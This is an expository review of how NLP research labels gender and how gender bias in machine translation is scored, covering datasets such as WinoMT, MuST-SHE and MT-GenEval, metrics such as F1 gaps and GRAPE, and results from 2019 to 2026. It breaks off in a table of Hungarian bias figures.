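### Labels without explanations

Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, complained that researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), which includes machine translation, often used gender as a variable without explaining what they meant by it or how they had assigned it. A widely cited 2002 study trained a program to predict authors' gender from texts in the British National Corpus, using the corpus's own gender labels without explaining where they came from.

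In another study, Rao and colleagues collected about 500 Twitter users of each gender, starting from accounts linked to sororities, fraternities, and hygiene products for men or women. They trained a program to predict those gender labels from the users' tweets. Larson points out that the researchers used people's online behaviour both to assign gender and to predict it. High accuracy would show that people who follow fraternities write alike, but not necessarily that men do.

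Psychologists have tried to measure gender more carefully. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, counts traits such as independence and athleticism as masculine and traits such as sympathy and loyalty as feminine. A later analysis of studies that used it found that women's masculinity scores had risen steadily over 15 years. Larson attributes the rise to gender roles changing while the questionnaire kept the stereotypes of its time. The same answers therefore meant something different in 1990 than in 1974.

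In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) reviewed 176 papers on gender bias to see how often gender labels went unexplained. They collected 126 of the papers in 2020 and sampled the other 50 from a search in 2021. In the first batch, 118 papers (94%) considered only men and women, compared with 41 (82%) in the second. The two batches came from different search methods, which may explain some of the drop. The share of papers that never clearly defined gender barely changed, from 62 of 126 (49%) to 24 of 50 (48%).

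These papers identified gender through stand-ins. Across both batches, 52 papers used pronouns, 46 used lists of gendered words and 29 used first names. Nine of the 50 later papers included more genders at least in theory, but more than half of those nine ran into limits when they tried to do so with data or participants.

Part of the reason is that researchers copy each other's categories. Devinney and colleagues quote a paper that assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that it did not mean to reject non-binary gender. The excuse is understandable, since a new score is much more useful if it can be compared with old ones, but if everyone reasons this way, the first dataset's categories become permanent.

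Cao and Daumé found a similar pattern in about 150 papers that mention the word "gender". Of the 27 that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, only three distinguished the two. Of the 84 that dealt with social gender and made it possible to tell whether they assumed it was binary, 93% did. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) observes that research on people who are not cisgender (whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth) usually goes under a separate LGBTQIA+ heading. A paper titled "gender bias" can therefore seem complete even if it compares only cisgender men with cisgender women.

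Human annotators also make assumptions about gender. Cao and Daumé gave crowdworkers passages from Wikipedia and asked which of two people a pronoun referred to. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, so the workers had been relying on gender to decide. Much of this reliance is reasonable, because "she" probably does refer to Rebekah rather than Thomas. But it means that annotators' labels, which researchers tend to treat as correct, contain guesses about gender.

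### Reading gender from faces

Automatic gender recognition is software that assigns a gender to people in photographs or videos. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on it from leading journals and conferences. Of these, 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a matter of physical features. In one paper, the software labelled a face female, and the researchers wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig", without considering that the label might be right.

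Keyes also read 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social networks. None of them mentioned transgender people or described how the software defined gender. One paper checked the software against users' own words. The software classified 82% of Twitter users whose profiles contained terms like "wife" or "mom" as female, and 86% of those with terms like "husband" or "dad" as male. In measurement theory, this is a test of convergent validity, and the software's labels differed from people's self-descriptions about one time in six. The test could not measure the software's accuracy for users outside the two categories.

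Keyes argues that although every classifier makes mistakes, this software's mistakes fall disproportionately on people whom other systems already misclassify, sometimes with serious results. Some papers propose using the software to monitor toilets and alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in, which for a transgender person could end with a call to the police. Keyes also argues that including more transgender people in the training data cannot fix the basic design, even if it reduced the mistakes, because the software assigns gender from outside, while being transgender means that one's own knowledge of one's gender takes priority over what others assign.

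That second argument is convincing if the label is supposed to record identity, but weaker if it is supposed to record perceived gender. An employer who discriminates against women acts on who looks like a woman, and Daniel's identity doesn't protect him from a heckler who takes him for a woman. A program trained on strangers' judgements of photographs might estimate those judgements fairly well. But its makers would have to call the output "perceived gender" and show whose perceptions it matched, and the papers Keyes read did neither.

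### Reading gender from names

The databases that researchers use to study science usually have no gender field, so researchers can infer gender from first names, which are easier to get than photographs. This works better for some names than for others. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) ran gender-guesser, a common tool, on the names of 4.5 million scientists. It assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian ones. Gender cues that are clear in Chinese characters, for example, can disappear when the name is spelled in English.

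Wang and colleagues studied what happens when people act on such labels. Some scientists now add a "citation diversity statement" to their papers, reporting the estimated share of women among the authors they cite. The team matched 216 papers that had a statement with 432 that did not, covering 40,719 references. Women's names made up 30.8% of cited authors in the papers with statements and 23.8% in the others, while the share of men's names hardly differed. After adjustment for field, region and other factors, the share of names that the software could not classify was 8.6 percentage points lower in the papers with statements. These papers also cited more authors with English names and fewer with Chinese, Japanese and Arab names.

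A plausible reason is that citing a Chinese woman whose gender the software cannot recognise does not raise the reported share of women. The citation data cannot prove this, since scientists who write such statements may differ from others in many ways. The data also do not show how many of the unclassified authors were women. According to the paper's abstract, women with such names received fewer citations, but the analysis counted names of unknown gender, many of which must belong to men.

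Two experiments with 2,250 recruits gave firmer evidence. In one, 750 Americans chose six academics for a real Facebook advertisement from a list of 24 men and six women. The list gave first names in English spelling and details such as research field and university, but not gender. Half the participants then learned what percentage of their choices were women, before everyone picked a seventh person.

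The other experiment used the same method with 1,500 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, of whom 1,443 finished. Their lists had one woman and five men from each of the four countries. The table shows how often the last pick was a woman.

| Participants | Woman chosen | Without gender feedback | With gender feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Western | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| American | East or Southeast Asian | 8.2% | 10.8% |
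| Italian and German | Western | 7.8% | 25.3% |
| Italian and German | East Asian | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| Chinese and South Korean | Western | 7.8% | 17.7% |
| Chinese and South Korean | East Asian | 8.1% | 9.0% |

Feedback clearly helped Western women, but its effect on the other women was too small to distinguish from zero in either experiment. Even Chinese and South Korean participants mostly responded by adding a Western woman. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether a name reveals gender in English, not on whether the person choosing knows the culture.

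General prejudice against Asian scholars does not easily explain the result, because in the second experiment participants without feedback chose East Asian women at least as often as Western women. But the experiments varied the feedback, not how easily participants could tell gender from the names. Adding "Ms" to half of the profiles would have directly tested whether difficulty reading gender from the names explains the result.

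These labelling errors are systematic, so they do not average out. A study that guesses authors' gender from their names and drops the names it cannot classify will mostly compare Western women with Western men. Its result could be accurate for that group but wrong about women in general.

### Can a test change gender and nothing else?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that even if every label were correct, sex would not be a trait that a researcher can change while holding everything else fixed.

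Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a widely used method of drawing causes as arrows between variables, distinguishes between the effect sex may have on admission directly and the effect it may have through the choice of department. He treats the direct effect as discrimination. To measure it, one imagines everybody applying to the same department, such as mathematics, and compares admissions when the forms are marked "male" with admissions when they are marked "female".

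The calculation assumes that each arrow can change without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this for sex. In their view, the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman, not a separate effect of some underlying trait. They compare separating sex from such expectations to asking for the effect of being Catholic after removing the Pope, Sunday Mass and the resurrection. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if the Church had none of these things, "Catholic" would mean something else.

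Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue against defining sex by the physical trait alone, because the social patterns attached to sex are what make the category worth protecting. They use earlobes as a comparison. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps cruel, but few would put this alongside sex discrimination, because society does not treat people differently according to their earlobes. If society steered everyone with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination in the familiar sense. A model that leaves out the social patterns therefore omits the reason for concern. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to race, and *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) likewise objects to treating race as a fixed attribute of individuals.

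Many tests of translation systems make a similar change. They use a minimal pair, two sentences that are identical except for one cue, such as "The nurse said that he was tired" and "The nurse said that she was tired". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not discuss pronouns, but their argument gives some reason for caution about what such a test measures. Replacing "she" with "he" changes more than one fact about the nurse, because a male nurse is less expected than a female one. If the system makes more mistakes with "he", it may be reacting to the unusual combination of "nurse" and "he" rather than to men as such.

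Documents about women differ from documents about men in more than their pronouns. A woman's biography might reveal her gender by mentioning maternity leave three paragraphs before the word "engineer". A system could handle "she" correctly in every minimal pair and still use the masculine form for that engineer.

The swap is still a good test of how a system responds to the word "she" in a certain kind of sentence. The tester controls the whole input, so any difference between the two translations (beyond the words that ought to change) must come from the pronoun or from chance in how the system picks its words. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that it is easy to change one fact about an individual and watch how a decision-maker responds, but they dispute the interpretation. Calling the result "the effect of gender" claims much more than the swap can show.

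### Keeping the categories and improving the labels

Without gender labels, researchers could not detect unequal treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could find the racial bias in the hospital algorithm only because they knew the patients' race. When Larson advised researchers to avoid using gender unless they needed it, a reviewer worried that this would discourage them from checking their systems for bias. Larson agreed that such checks need the category and asked only that researchers plan for it carefully from the start. Even Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to keep modelling sex and race, but to explain what makes up each category.

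Keyes and Larson both prefer to ask people their gender. Self-report leaves people with authority over their own identity and avoids the errors of software that guesses gender from faces or names. But a website that offers only "male" and "female" forces some users to give a false answer or none, and two people who both write "female" may mean different things by it. Self-report also doesn't measure perceived gender. Larson notes that a researcher studying whether a teacher treats boys and girls differently may need to know what gender the teacher thinks each pupil is.

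Stating a definition takes a sentence or two and lets readers judge whether the label fits the research question. Larson's own study of student writing gave participants an empty text box and got eight different gender labels. He grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as Gender F, and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as Gender M. He admits that this produced another binary, but because he published the grouping, critics can see how the binary arose.

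Recording more than two values can reveal failures that a binary test would miss. Cao and Daumé found that five English-language systems detected at least 95% of uses of "he" and "she" as references to people, but only about 13% of newer pronouns such as "xe". But some groups will be small, so estimates for them will be imprecise. If a survey of 1,000 people includes ten who are non-binary, and a system fails for three of them, the estimated failure rate is 30% with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. It is better to deliberately collect more cases than to merge the ten into another group, which would hide the problem, or to drop them, which would leave non-binary people out of the results. Cao and Daumé, for example, assembled 95 documents from sources such as LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction, and more than half of the pronouns in those documents were "they" or newer forms.

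## How is a translation scored when the source states the person's gender?

If an English sentence calls a doctor "her", a Spanish speaker can check in a few seconds whether the doctor is feminine in the translation. Checking thousands of translations, for several systems and languages, requires software. Many of the problems with WinoMT and the tests that followed it come from what that software does and how researchers combine its results.

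### From a sentence to a score

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT by combining Winogender and WinoBias, two earlier sets of sentences that test whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence describes people by their roles and contains a pronoun, and a label records which person the pronoun refers to and that person's gender. For "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the label records that "her" refers to the doctor, who is female. Scoring takes four steps.

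1. The system under test translates the sentence, perhaps as *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que la ayudara en la operación*.
2. A program called fast_align matches the English words to the Spanish ones. It learns the matches from the translations themselves, by finding words that keep turning up together, and here it links "the doctor" to *el doctor*.
3. A second program, different for each group of languages, reads the gender from the form of the word and its article. *El doctor* is masculine.
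4. A script compares this with the label. The label is female, so the translation counts as wrong.

The nurse does not affect the score, because the English gives no clue to the nurse's gender. The method does not need a human reference translation, so researchers can extend it to any language for which software can detect the gender of a word. For Arabic, the software only has to check for one letter, the *ta marbuta*, which marks feminine words.

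WinoMT has 3,888 sentences, 3,168 from WinoBias and 720 from Winogender. About 1,820 are labeled masculine and about as many are labeled feminine. Based on American employment statistics, 1,584 sentences match the gender stereotype for the job and 1,584 go against it.

The remaining 240 sentences are labelled neutral, and they lower every score. Languages such as Spanish and Italian rarely have a neutral form for a job, so a system can hardly get these sentences right. Even a system that never misread a "he" or "she" would score only about 94%. In results from Manna and colleagues, TowerInstruct, an LLM with extra training in translation, got 72.9% of the masculine sentences and 52.0% of the feminine ones right in Italian. Its overall score of 58.6% is what those two figures give if every neutral sentence counts as an error. By the same arithmetic, a system that made everyone masculine would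 score 47%.

### Accuracy and two gaps

Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the gender of the translation matches the label. Stanovsky and colleagues add two measures of bias, which they describe as differences in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For the feminine, precision is the share of feminine translations that should be feminine, and recall is the share of sentences about women that come out feminine. Then

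F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system translates 100 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she". It translates 90 of the men as masculine and ten as feminine, and 50 of the women as feminine and 50 as masculine. Its feminine precision is 50 out of 60, or 83%, and its feminine recall is 50%, so its feminine F1 is 62.5%. Its masculine precision is 90 out of 140, or 64%, and its masculine recall is 90%, so its masculine F1 is 75%. The gender gap is the masculine F1 minus the feminine F1, or 12.5 points. The system gets women wrong five times as often as men, but the gap is only 12.5 points because each woman translated as masculine also lowers the masculine precision.

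The stereotype gap is the score on sentences that match the stereotype minus the score on sentences that go against it. The paper says this gap also uses F1, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, points out that the published code uses plain accuracy.

The two gaps reveal different faults, as a hypothetical test of three very simple systems can show. The test has equal numbers of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses.

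| Imaginary system | Accuracy | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the pronoun | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes everyone masculine | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Makes all doctors masculine and all nurses feminine | 50 | 0 | 100 |

A system that translates everyone as masculine has no stereotype gap, because it is equally accurate on stereotypical sentences and on the others. It gets the male doctor right and the female nurse wrong in the first group, and the male nurse right and the female doctor wrong in the second. A system that assigns gender only by stereotype has no gender gap, because it makes as many mistakes about men as about women.

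### Microsoft's German and the other results of 2019

The real systems of 2019 fell between these extremes. Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial ones, and these are their results for German.

| System | Accuracy | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Google Translate | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
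| SYSTRAN | 48.6 | 34.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft had the best accuracy and no gender gap, but the largest stereotype gap of the four systems. The more accurate a system was, the larger its stereotype gap. The imaginary systems suggest that this is because a system that seldom uses feminine forms has little chance to show a stereotype. SYSTRAN leaned heavily towards masculine forms. Microsoft used feminine forms much more freely, but was more likely to use them correctly for a nurse than for a doctor.

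None of the three columns is wrong, but they can support different conclusions. Microsoft's German had no gender gap and was also the most stereotyped of the four. A small stereotype gap is good only if accuracy is high, and reporting a single "bias score" from WinoMT means choosing which fault to count.

Across the eight target languages, the commercial systems' accuracy ranged from 28.9% (SYSTRAN in Ukrainian) to 74.1% (Microsoft in German). Two academic systems scored 49.4% (French) and 52.5% (German). Every system was more accurate with stereotypical roles, and all were clearly more accurate with men except Microsoft's in German.

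Stanovsky and colleagues also tested whether stereotyped adjectives could counteract stereotypes about jobs. They put "pretty" before every woman's role and "handsome" before every man's, so that the test sentence began "The pretty doctor", and ran the set through Google Translate again. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. In one Spanish translation, a baker referred to as "she" in the English changed from *el panadero* to *la panadera bonita*.

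They don't propose adding adjectives as a remedy, since whoever adds them must already know whom each pronoun refers to. But adding them does show that the system could produce *panadera* and had failed to use the pronoun. Stereotypes may not fully explain this failure, because "pretty" is right next to "baker", while "she" comes later and could in principle refer to the janitor also in the sentence.

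### Errors that belong to the tools

The alignment program can match the wrong words, and the second program can misread a gender. To see how often this happened, Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers mark the gender in 100 translations for each system and language, 9,600 judgements in all. The software agreed with the speakers 87% of the time on average and more than 85% of the time in every language. The speakers agreed with each other only 90% of the time because some translations made little sense.

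An agreement of 87% is enough to establish a gap of 30 points, but it is weak support for ranking two systems that are two or three points apart, especially because the mistakes are not random. The Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look the same without vowel marks. French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel for both genders. Stanovsky and colleagues also list occupations with only one form, such as the Spanish *sastre* (tailor), for which no correct feminine answer exists.

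If the software finds no gender, the sentence counts as an error. This probably explains why all 11 of the 2019 scores for Italian, Russian and Ukrainian were below the 47% that a system would get by making everyone masculine. To score that low, a system would have to regularly get the pronouns backwards, which is hard to believe, or produce many translations in which the software found no usable gender. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports one cause for Russian, where the software labels some masculine job titles "neutral" because Russian speakers use them for women too. A low Russian score may therefore reflect the software as much as the translation.

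Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Invented sentences give the tester control but may introduce their own biases, and WinoMT inherits any faults in the two datasets it was built from. They call the test only a proxy for gender bias and warn that a set of this size would be easy to overfit: a developer could tune a system to these sentences without improving it elsewhere. They wanted larger test sets and natural text.

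### Sentences without a puzzle

Some WinoMT sentences require reasoning to work out whom the pronoun refers to. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", "she" could grammatically be either person, but readers infer that she is the librarian because librarians know about books. A system that makes the librarian masculine may have failed to make this inference rather than mishandled gender.

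In *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, Renduchintala and Williams (2022) used sentences that require no reasoning to identify the person's gender. They wrote a small grammar that generates sentences such as "My nurse is a good father" and "My sister is a carpenter", in which the job and the gendered word must refer to the same person. The largest version of their set has 1.8 million sentences, and they tested four freely available models on translation from English into 20 languages.

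The models still made many mistakes. The best results were 74% correct for Portuguese and 73% for German, both from the larger M2M-100 model, and no model got more than 44% right in Urdu. The errors again followed stereotypes, and more strongly for women. In German, the same model was 13 points less accurate for men in typically female jobs than for men in typically male ones, and 31 points less accurate for women in typically male jobs than for women in typically female ones. Nearly every language and model showed the same imbalance. The errors on WinoMT therefore cannot all be due to difficult pronouns.

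Renduchintala and Williams also counted inconclusive translations separately from wrong ones. A translation was inconclusive if, for example, the model translated "engineer" as *ingeniería*, which means engineering. Leaving these out changes some comparisons. The larger M2M-100 model got 63% right in Spanish, ten points lower than in German, but 17% of its Spanish translations were inconclusive, compared with 1% of its German ones. Among translations whose gender could be determined, it was right 76% of the time in Spanish and 74% in German.

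This much control produces some very strange English, such as "The engineer is her emotional mother". A model that fails on such a sentence might still do well enough on the sentences people actually write.

### Natural speech

Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues had already built a test from natural language in *Gender in Danger?* (2020). Their set, MuST-SHE, contains 2,136 short extracts from TED talks by 273 speakers, with translations into Italian and French, and later Spanish. For every correct human translation, they made a wrong one that differs only in the gendered words, such as *nato* instead of *nata* for "born".

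They first compared systems' output with both versions using BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. One system, which transcribed the speech and then translated the text, scored 24.1 against the correct Italian versions and 22.4 against the wrong ones. The scores were close because only about one word in 15 was marked for gender. When the researchers told the system each speaker's gender, its share of correct gendered words rose from 41.1% to 48.0%, but its BLEU score fell to 23.8.

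They therefore also counted the gendered words directly. In about half the extracts, the wording reveals the person's gender, as in a remark about "these older women". For women in these extracts, the Italian output contained 48.9% of the gendered words in the correct form and 15.7% in the wrong form. The rest were missing, often because the system had chosen a different word. For men, the figures were 51.2% and 10.8%. Of the gendered words that did appear, the system used the correct form 76% of the time for women and 83% for men. In French, the figures were 78% and 80%.

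These gaps are small compared with those Renduchintala and Williams found, although the systems differ. One likely reason is that speakers seldom use a pronoun that contradicts a stereotype, whereas half of the occupational sentences in WinoMT do so by design. A natural test is better for estimating how often errors occur, though an artificial one shows more clearly what provokes them.

In the other half of MuST-SHE, people talk about themselves, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) notes that such sentences contain no linguistic information about gender, so only the voice could provide a clue. The system that worked from a transcript got 15.9% of women's gendered words right in Italian and 34.5% wrong. These errors show the masculine default, not a failure to follow the source. A system that used the voice would be guessing gender from a person's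 body, with the same risks as guessing it from a face.

### Natural sentences in pairs

Real sentences about women and men differ in topic as well as gender. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) controlled for this by having annotators swap the gender in sentences from Wikipedia. For example, they changed "Her family moved to the midwest" to "His family moved to the midwest" and replaced the nuns who taught her with monks. The test has 300 such pairs for translation from English into each of eight languages: Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

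Each pair has one sentence about a woman and one about a man, and human translators translated both. If a system's translation of the woman's sentence contains a word found only in the human translation of the man's, that is a sign of an error, and the same check applies in reverse. The system gets credit only if both of its translations pass, so it cannot score by always guessing the same gender.

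The rule is simple and needs no software to analyse grammar, but it can miss errors, such as a masculine synonym that the human translator did not use. Currey and colleagues compared the rule with human judgements on another part of their test and found F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.89. They could not make this comparison for the pairs because the human judges disagreed too much.

They trained their own systems to see whether the test registered improvements. After they added gender-balanced training data that included surrounding sentences, the share of correct pairs rose from 71.0% to 76.0% in German, from 63.0% to 75.3% in French and from 79.7% to 91.0% in Russian.

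The researchers also used the pairs to compare the general quality of translations about men and women. Three commercial systems scored 9.6 BLEU points higher on average for the masculine versions. The difference was close to zero in Arabic and reached 15.3 points in Russian. Some of the difference must come from the gendered words themselves, since a wrong *he* or *she* also lowers BLEU. But a German speaker who checked the most extreme cases found that the systems often translated other parts of the sentence worse when it was about a woman. One system the researchers had trained translated "I wanted my father back" more or less correctly, but turned "I wanted my mother back" into a sentence about taking care of her.

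The rewriting also introduced some human bias. One annotator, asked to rewrite a sentence about a nurse in the masculine, changed "nurse" to "male nurse", although the instructions prohibited this.

### A clue in an earlier sentence

A second part of MT-GenEval tests whether systems use clues from earlier sentences. It has 1,100 Wikipedia sentences that mention a professional without indicating their gender, each with an earlier sentence that does. In one, "he wriggles free" comes just before "The librarian is then run over by a car", so the librarian should be *el bibliotecario* in Spanish.

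Professional translators judged the output of the three commercial systems from 2022 and found the right gender in only 50.5% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the system and language. These results are close to the roughly 50% that a system would get by ignoring the earlier sentence, since half the people were women and half were men.

The automatic rule gives more favorable results. Currey and colleagues trained one system on single sentences, so it had no access to the clue, but it still scored between 62.5% and 66.7% under the rule in the three languages they tried. They suggest that it picked up hints from other words in the sentence. The rule could also have raised its score by counting translations with none of the telltale words as correct. Including the surrounding text in the training raised the German score from 66.7% to 73.6%.

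### Translating into English

Scoring is much easier for translation into English, because a program can look for "he" or "she" in the output. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a test with 13 sets of passages in 26 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Lingala and Oromo. A program scores the 1,744 passages for translation into English, each with only one person whose gender matters. People have to judge another 1,888 passages, which are for translation out of English.

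Some passages test known weaknesses. The Spanish sentence *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria* means "She came at once when she heard, because she is a good librarian." The Spanish reveals her gender only in the last words, but an English translation has to begin with "She". Other passages, in languages such as Finnish, indicate gender only through a noun like *isä* (father).

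In December 2023, seven systems had overall accuracies between 92.7% and 99.1%, with GPT-4 the most accurate. All seven did worse when the right word was "she". Robinson and colleagues split the results by gender, language and set of passages, and reported each system's worst result for any one group. These ranged from 14.3% to 71.4%. GPT-4's worst was 66.7%, in Lingala.

These worst cases are useful for finding faults but unreliable as measurements. Six of the seven figures are exact sevenths (71.4% is five out of seven) and the other is two-thirds, so the groups may well contain only a handful of passages each. Among dozens of groups that small, some will score badly partly by chance.

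The overall figures are far higher than anything on WinoMT, but many of the passages are easier than WinoMT's sentences, the systems are newer, and the scoring avoids most of the tools' mistakes. The higher figures therefore don't mean that translation into English is nearly solved while translation out of it is not.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Systems have clearly improved since 2019, though unevenly across languages. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used sentences from WinoMT in 1,582 minimal pairs and counted a pair as correct only if the system got both the "he" and the "she" version right. Its table includes Gemma2, a general-purpose LLM, and two models that other developers made by training Gemma2 further on translation.

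| Translation from English into | Gemma2 | GemmaX2 | TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2% | 43.2% | 64.3% |
| French | 10.4% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| German | 23.9% | 68.1% | 79.9% |
| Spanish | 20.4% | 72.2% | 87.0% |

A pair that fails can still contain one correct translation, so TowerPlus must have translated between 87% and 93.5% of individual sentences correctly into Spanish, and between 64% and 82% into Italian. In 2019, the best commercial system got 59.4% right in Spanish and 42.4% in Italian, or about 63% and 45% without the neutral sentences. The comparison is rough because the sentences are not exactly the same. WinoMT has been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on it. Robinson and colleagues used newly generated passages because of this risk.

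Even the improved models treat "she" differently from "he". Manna and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model uses to choose the next one. When they switched off up to 20 of the heads that responded most to the pronoun, feminine translations got much worse while masculine ones hardly changed. They suggest that these models default to the masculine unless the pronoun overrides it.

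Kappl's test avoids the pronoun problem in another way, by starting from German, where the noun itself usually gives the gender. *Die Managerin* can only mean a woman, yet Google Translate translated it into Spanish as the masculine *el gerente*. On 288 such sentences, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, preserved the gender in 95.8% of cases in Spanish, 89.4% in French, 75.5% in Italian and 55.4% in Russian. It scored higher than the five conventional systems in all seven target languages, and its gender gap averaged 2.4 points, compared with 11.9 across all six systems. Google's scores ranged from 42.7% in Russian to 66.8% in Spanish.

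Kappl wonders whether the Russian score is low because OpenAI had too little training data from Russian users. A simpler explanation is that the software tends to classify Russian masculine forms as neutral. Kappl also reports that the alignment program worked poorly on German sentences and left many genders unknown, so the true accuracies are probably higher.

Systems that translate speech vary even more. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, ran 21 of them on WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT. They express the gender gap as a percentage of the masculine F1, so their figures are not comparable with those from 2019. F1 scores of 80 for men and 60 for women would give a gap of 20 points by the 2019 measure and 25% by theirs. Phi-4-Multimodal had a gap of 65.8% by the newer measure, while the more recent models Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni had gaps of 8.6% and 12.2%.

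In systems that first transcribe the speech and then translate the text, the gap depended almost entirely on the LLM that did the translating. With Whisper as the speech recogniser, the gap was 26.1% with Gemma3 and −3.9% with Tower+, meaning Tower+ did slightly better with women. The two combinations scored almost the same on a standard test of general translation quality, 92.9 and 93.2 out of 100, so a buyer couldn't tell from that test that their gender gaps differed.

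The largest commercial models still make mistakes of this kind. In July 2026, Manna and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sentence about a cook who made soup for a housekeeper "because he helped clean the room", and it translated "housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante*. The same form was used for another housekeeper in September 2025. WinoMT counts this as an error, but the expected masculine form, *il governante*, normally means a ruler in Italian, so a good translator would have to use another word for the man.

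## How is bias scored when the source leaves gender open?

Accuracy scores do not work for gender-ambiguous sentences because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* points out, no single correct label can describe what a system ought to do with them. A tester instead has to count the masculine and feminine forms in many translations and compare the result with a reference distribution, which is the tester's value judgment about what mix of genders the system should produce.

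### Four verdicts on one word

In a hypothetical example, a system translates 100 sentences about an engineer of unknown gender, using the masculine in 90 and the feminine in 10.

| Standard | Masculine translations expected | Verdict on the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| An even split | 50 | 40 too many |
| A workforce that is 85% male | 85 | 5 too many |
| A survey in which 95% of people picture a man | 95 | 5 too few |
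| A rule that ambiguity must be kept | 0 | All 100 translations are wrong, including the feminine ones |

The system can be judged heavily biased towards men, slightly biased towards men, slightly biased towards women, or wrong every time. The two verdicts of slight bias are also statistically weak. If the 100 sentences are a random sample of what people write about engineers, the margin of error is about plus or minus six points, so the true masculine share could be 85% or 95%.

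Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues turn comparisons of this kind into a score called GRAPE (Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs). For either gender,

GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

A score of 0 means that the system uses a gender as often as the reference does, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means never. In the engineer example, the masculine scores are +0.80 against the even split, +0.06 against the workforce and −0.05 against the survey. The feminine scores are −0.80, −0.33 and +1.00. Compared with the survey, the system uses the masculine 5% less often and the feminine 100% more often, although both figures describe the same difference of five translations.

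GRAPE cannot represent the fourth verdict because it excludes translations that avoid gender. These made up less than 15% of translations on average in the tests by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues. Some researchers report only the masculine share, as Manna and colleagues do with their Prior Bias measure.

### Whose workforce?

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, assumed that a translation tool may reflect society's inequality but should not exceed it. They put 1,019 job titles from American labour statistics into sentences like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish and Japanese. Google Translate's English versions used "she" in 11.8% of cases, "he" in 58.9% and a neutral pronoun in 15.9%. They could not find a pronoun in the rest. Women's average share of these occupations was 35.9%.

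The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 11.8% is a share of all the translations, while the labour figure covers only men and women. Among translations with "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", which is still less than half of the labour figure. The results also varied widely between languages. "She" made up about 37% of the gendered pronouns for Hungarian and 38% for Finnish, slightly more than women's share of the jobs, but none for Japanese. Some of the Hungarian cases may not have left gender open. The word that Prates and colleagues give for "nurse", *ápolónő*, ends in *nő*, which means "woman", so "she" is correct.

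Comparing Hungarian sentences with American job statistics is also open to question. Farkas and Németh (2020) used statistics from both countries in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, arguing that a system could have learned its associations from texts written in either society. They ran 742 Hungarian job titles through Google Translate in April 2020, after removing titles that reveal gender. The system used "he" for 79% and "she" for 21%.

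Each job appeared in one sentence and received one pronoun, so the system could not have matched a 60:40 split. Farkas and Németh therefore compared it with the best that a system with one answer per job can do, which is to choose the majority gender. If 60% of the people in a job are women, "she" misrepresents 40% of them and "he" misrepresents 60%. The bias score is

B = (actual error − smallest possible error) / smallest possible error

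For this job, "he" scores (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5 and "she" scores 0. The third reference in the table is a survey of what Hungarians think of 100 of the jobs.

| Reference | Jobs with the wrong pronoun | Jobs that should be "she" but came out as "he" | Jobs that should be "he" but came out as "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
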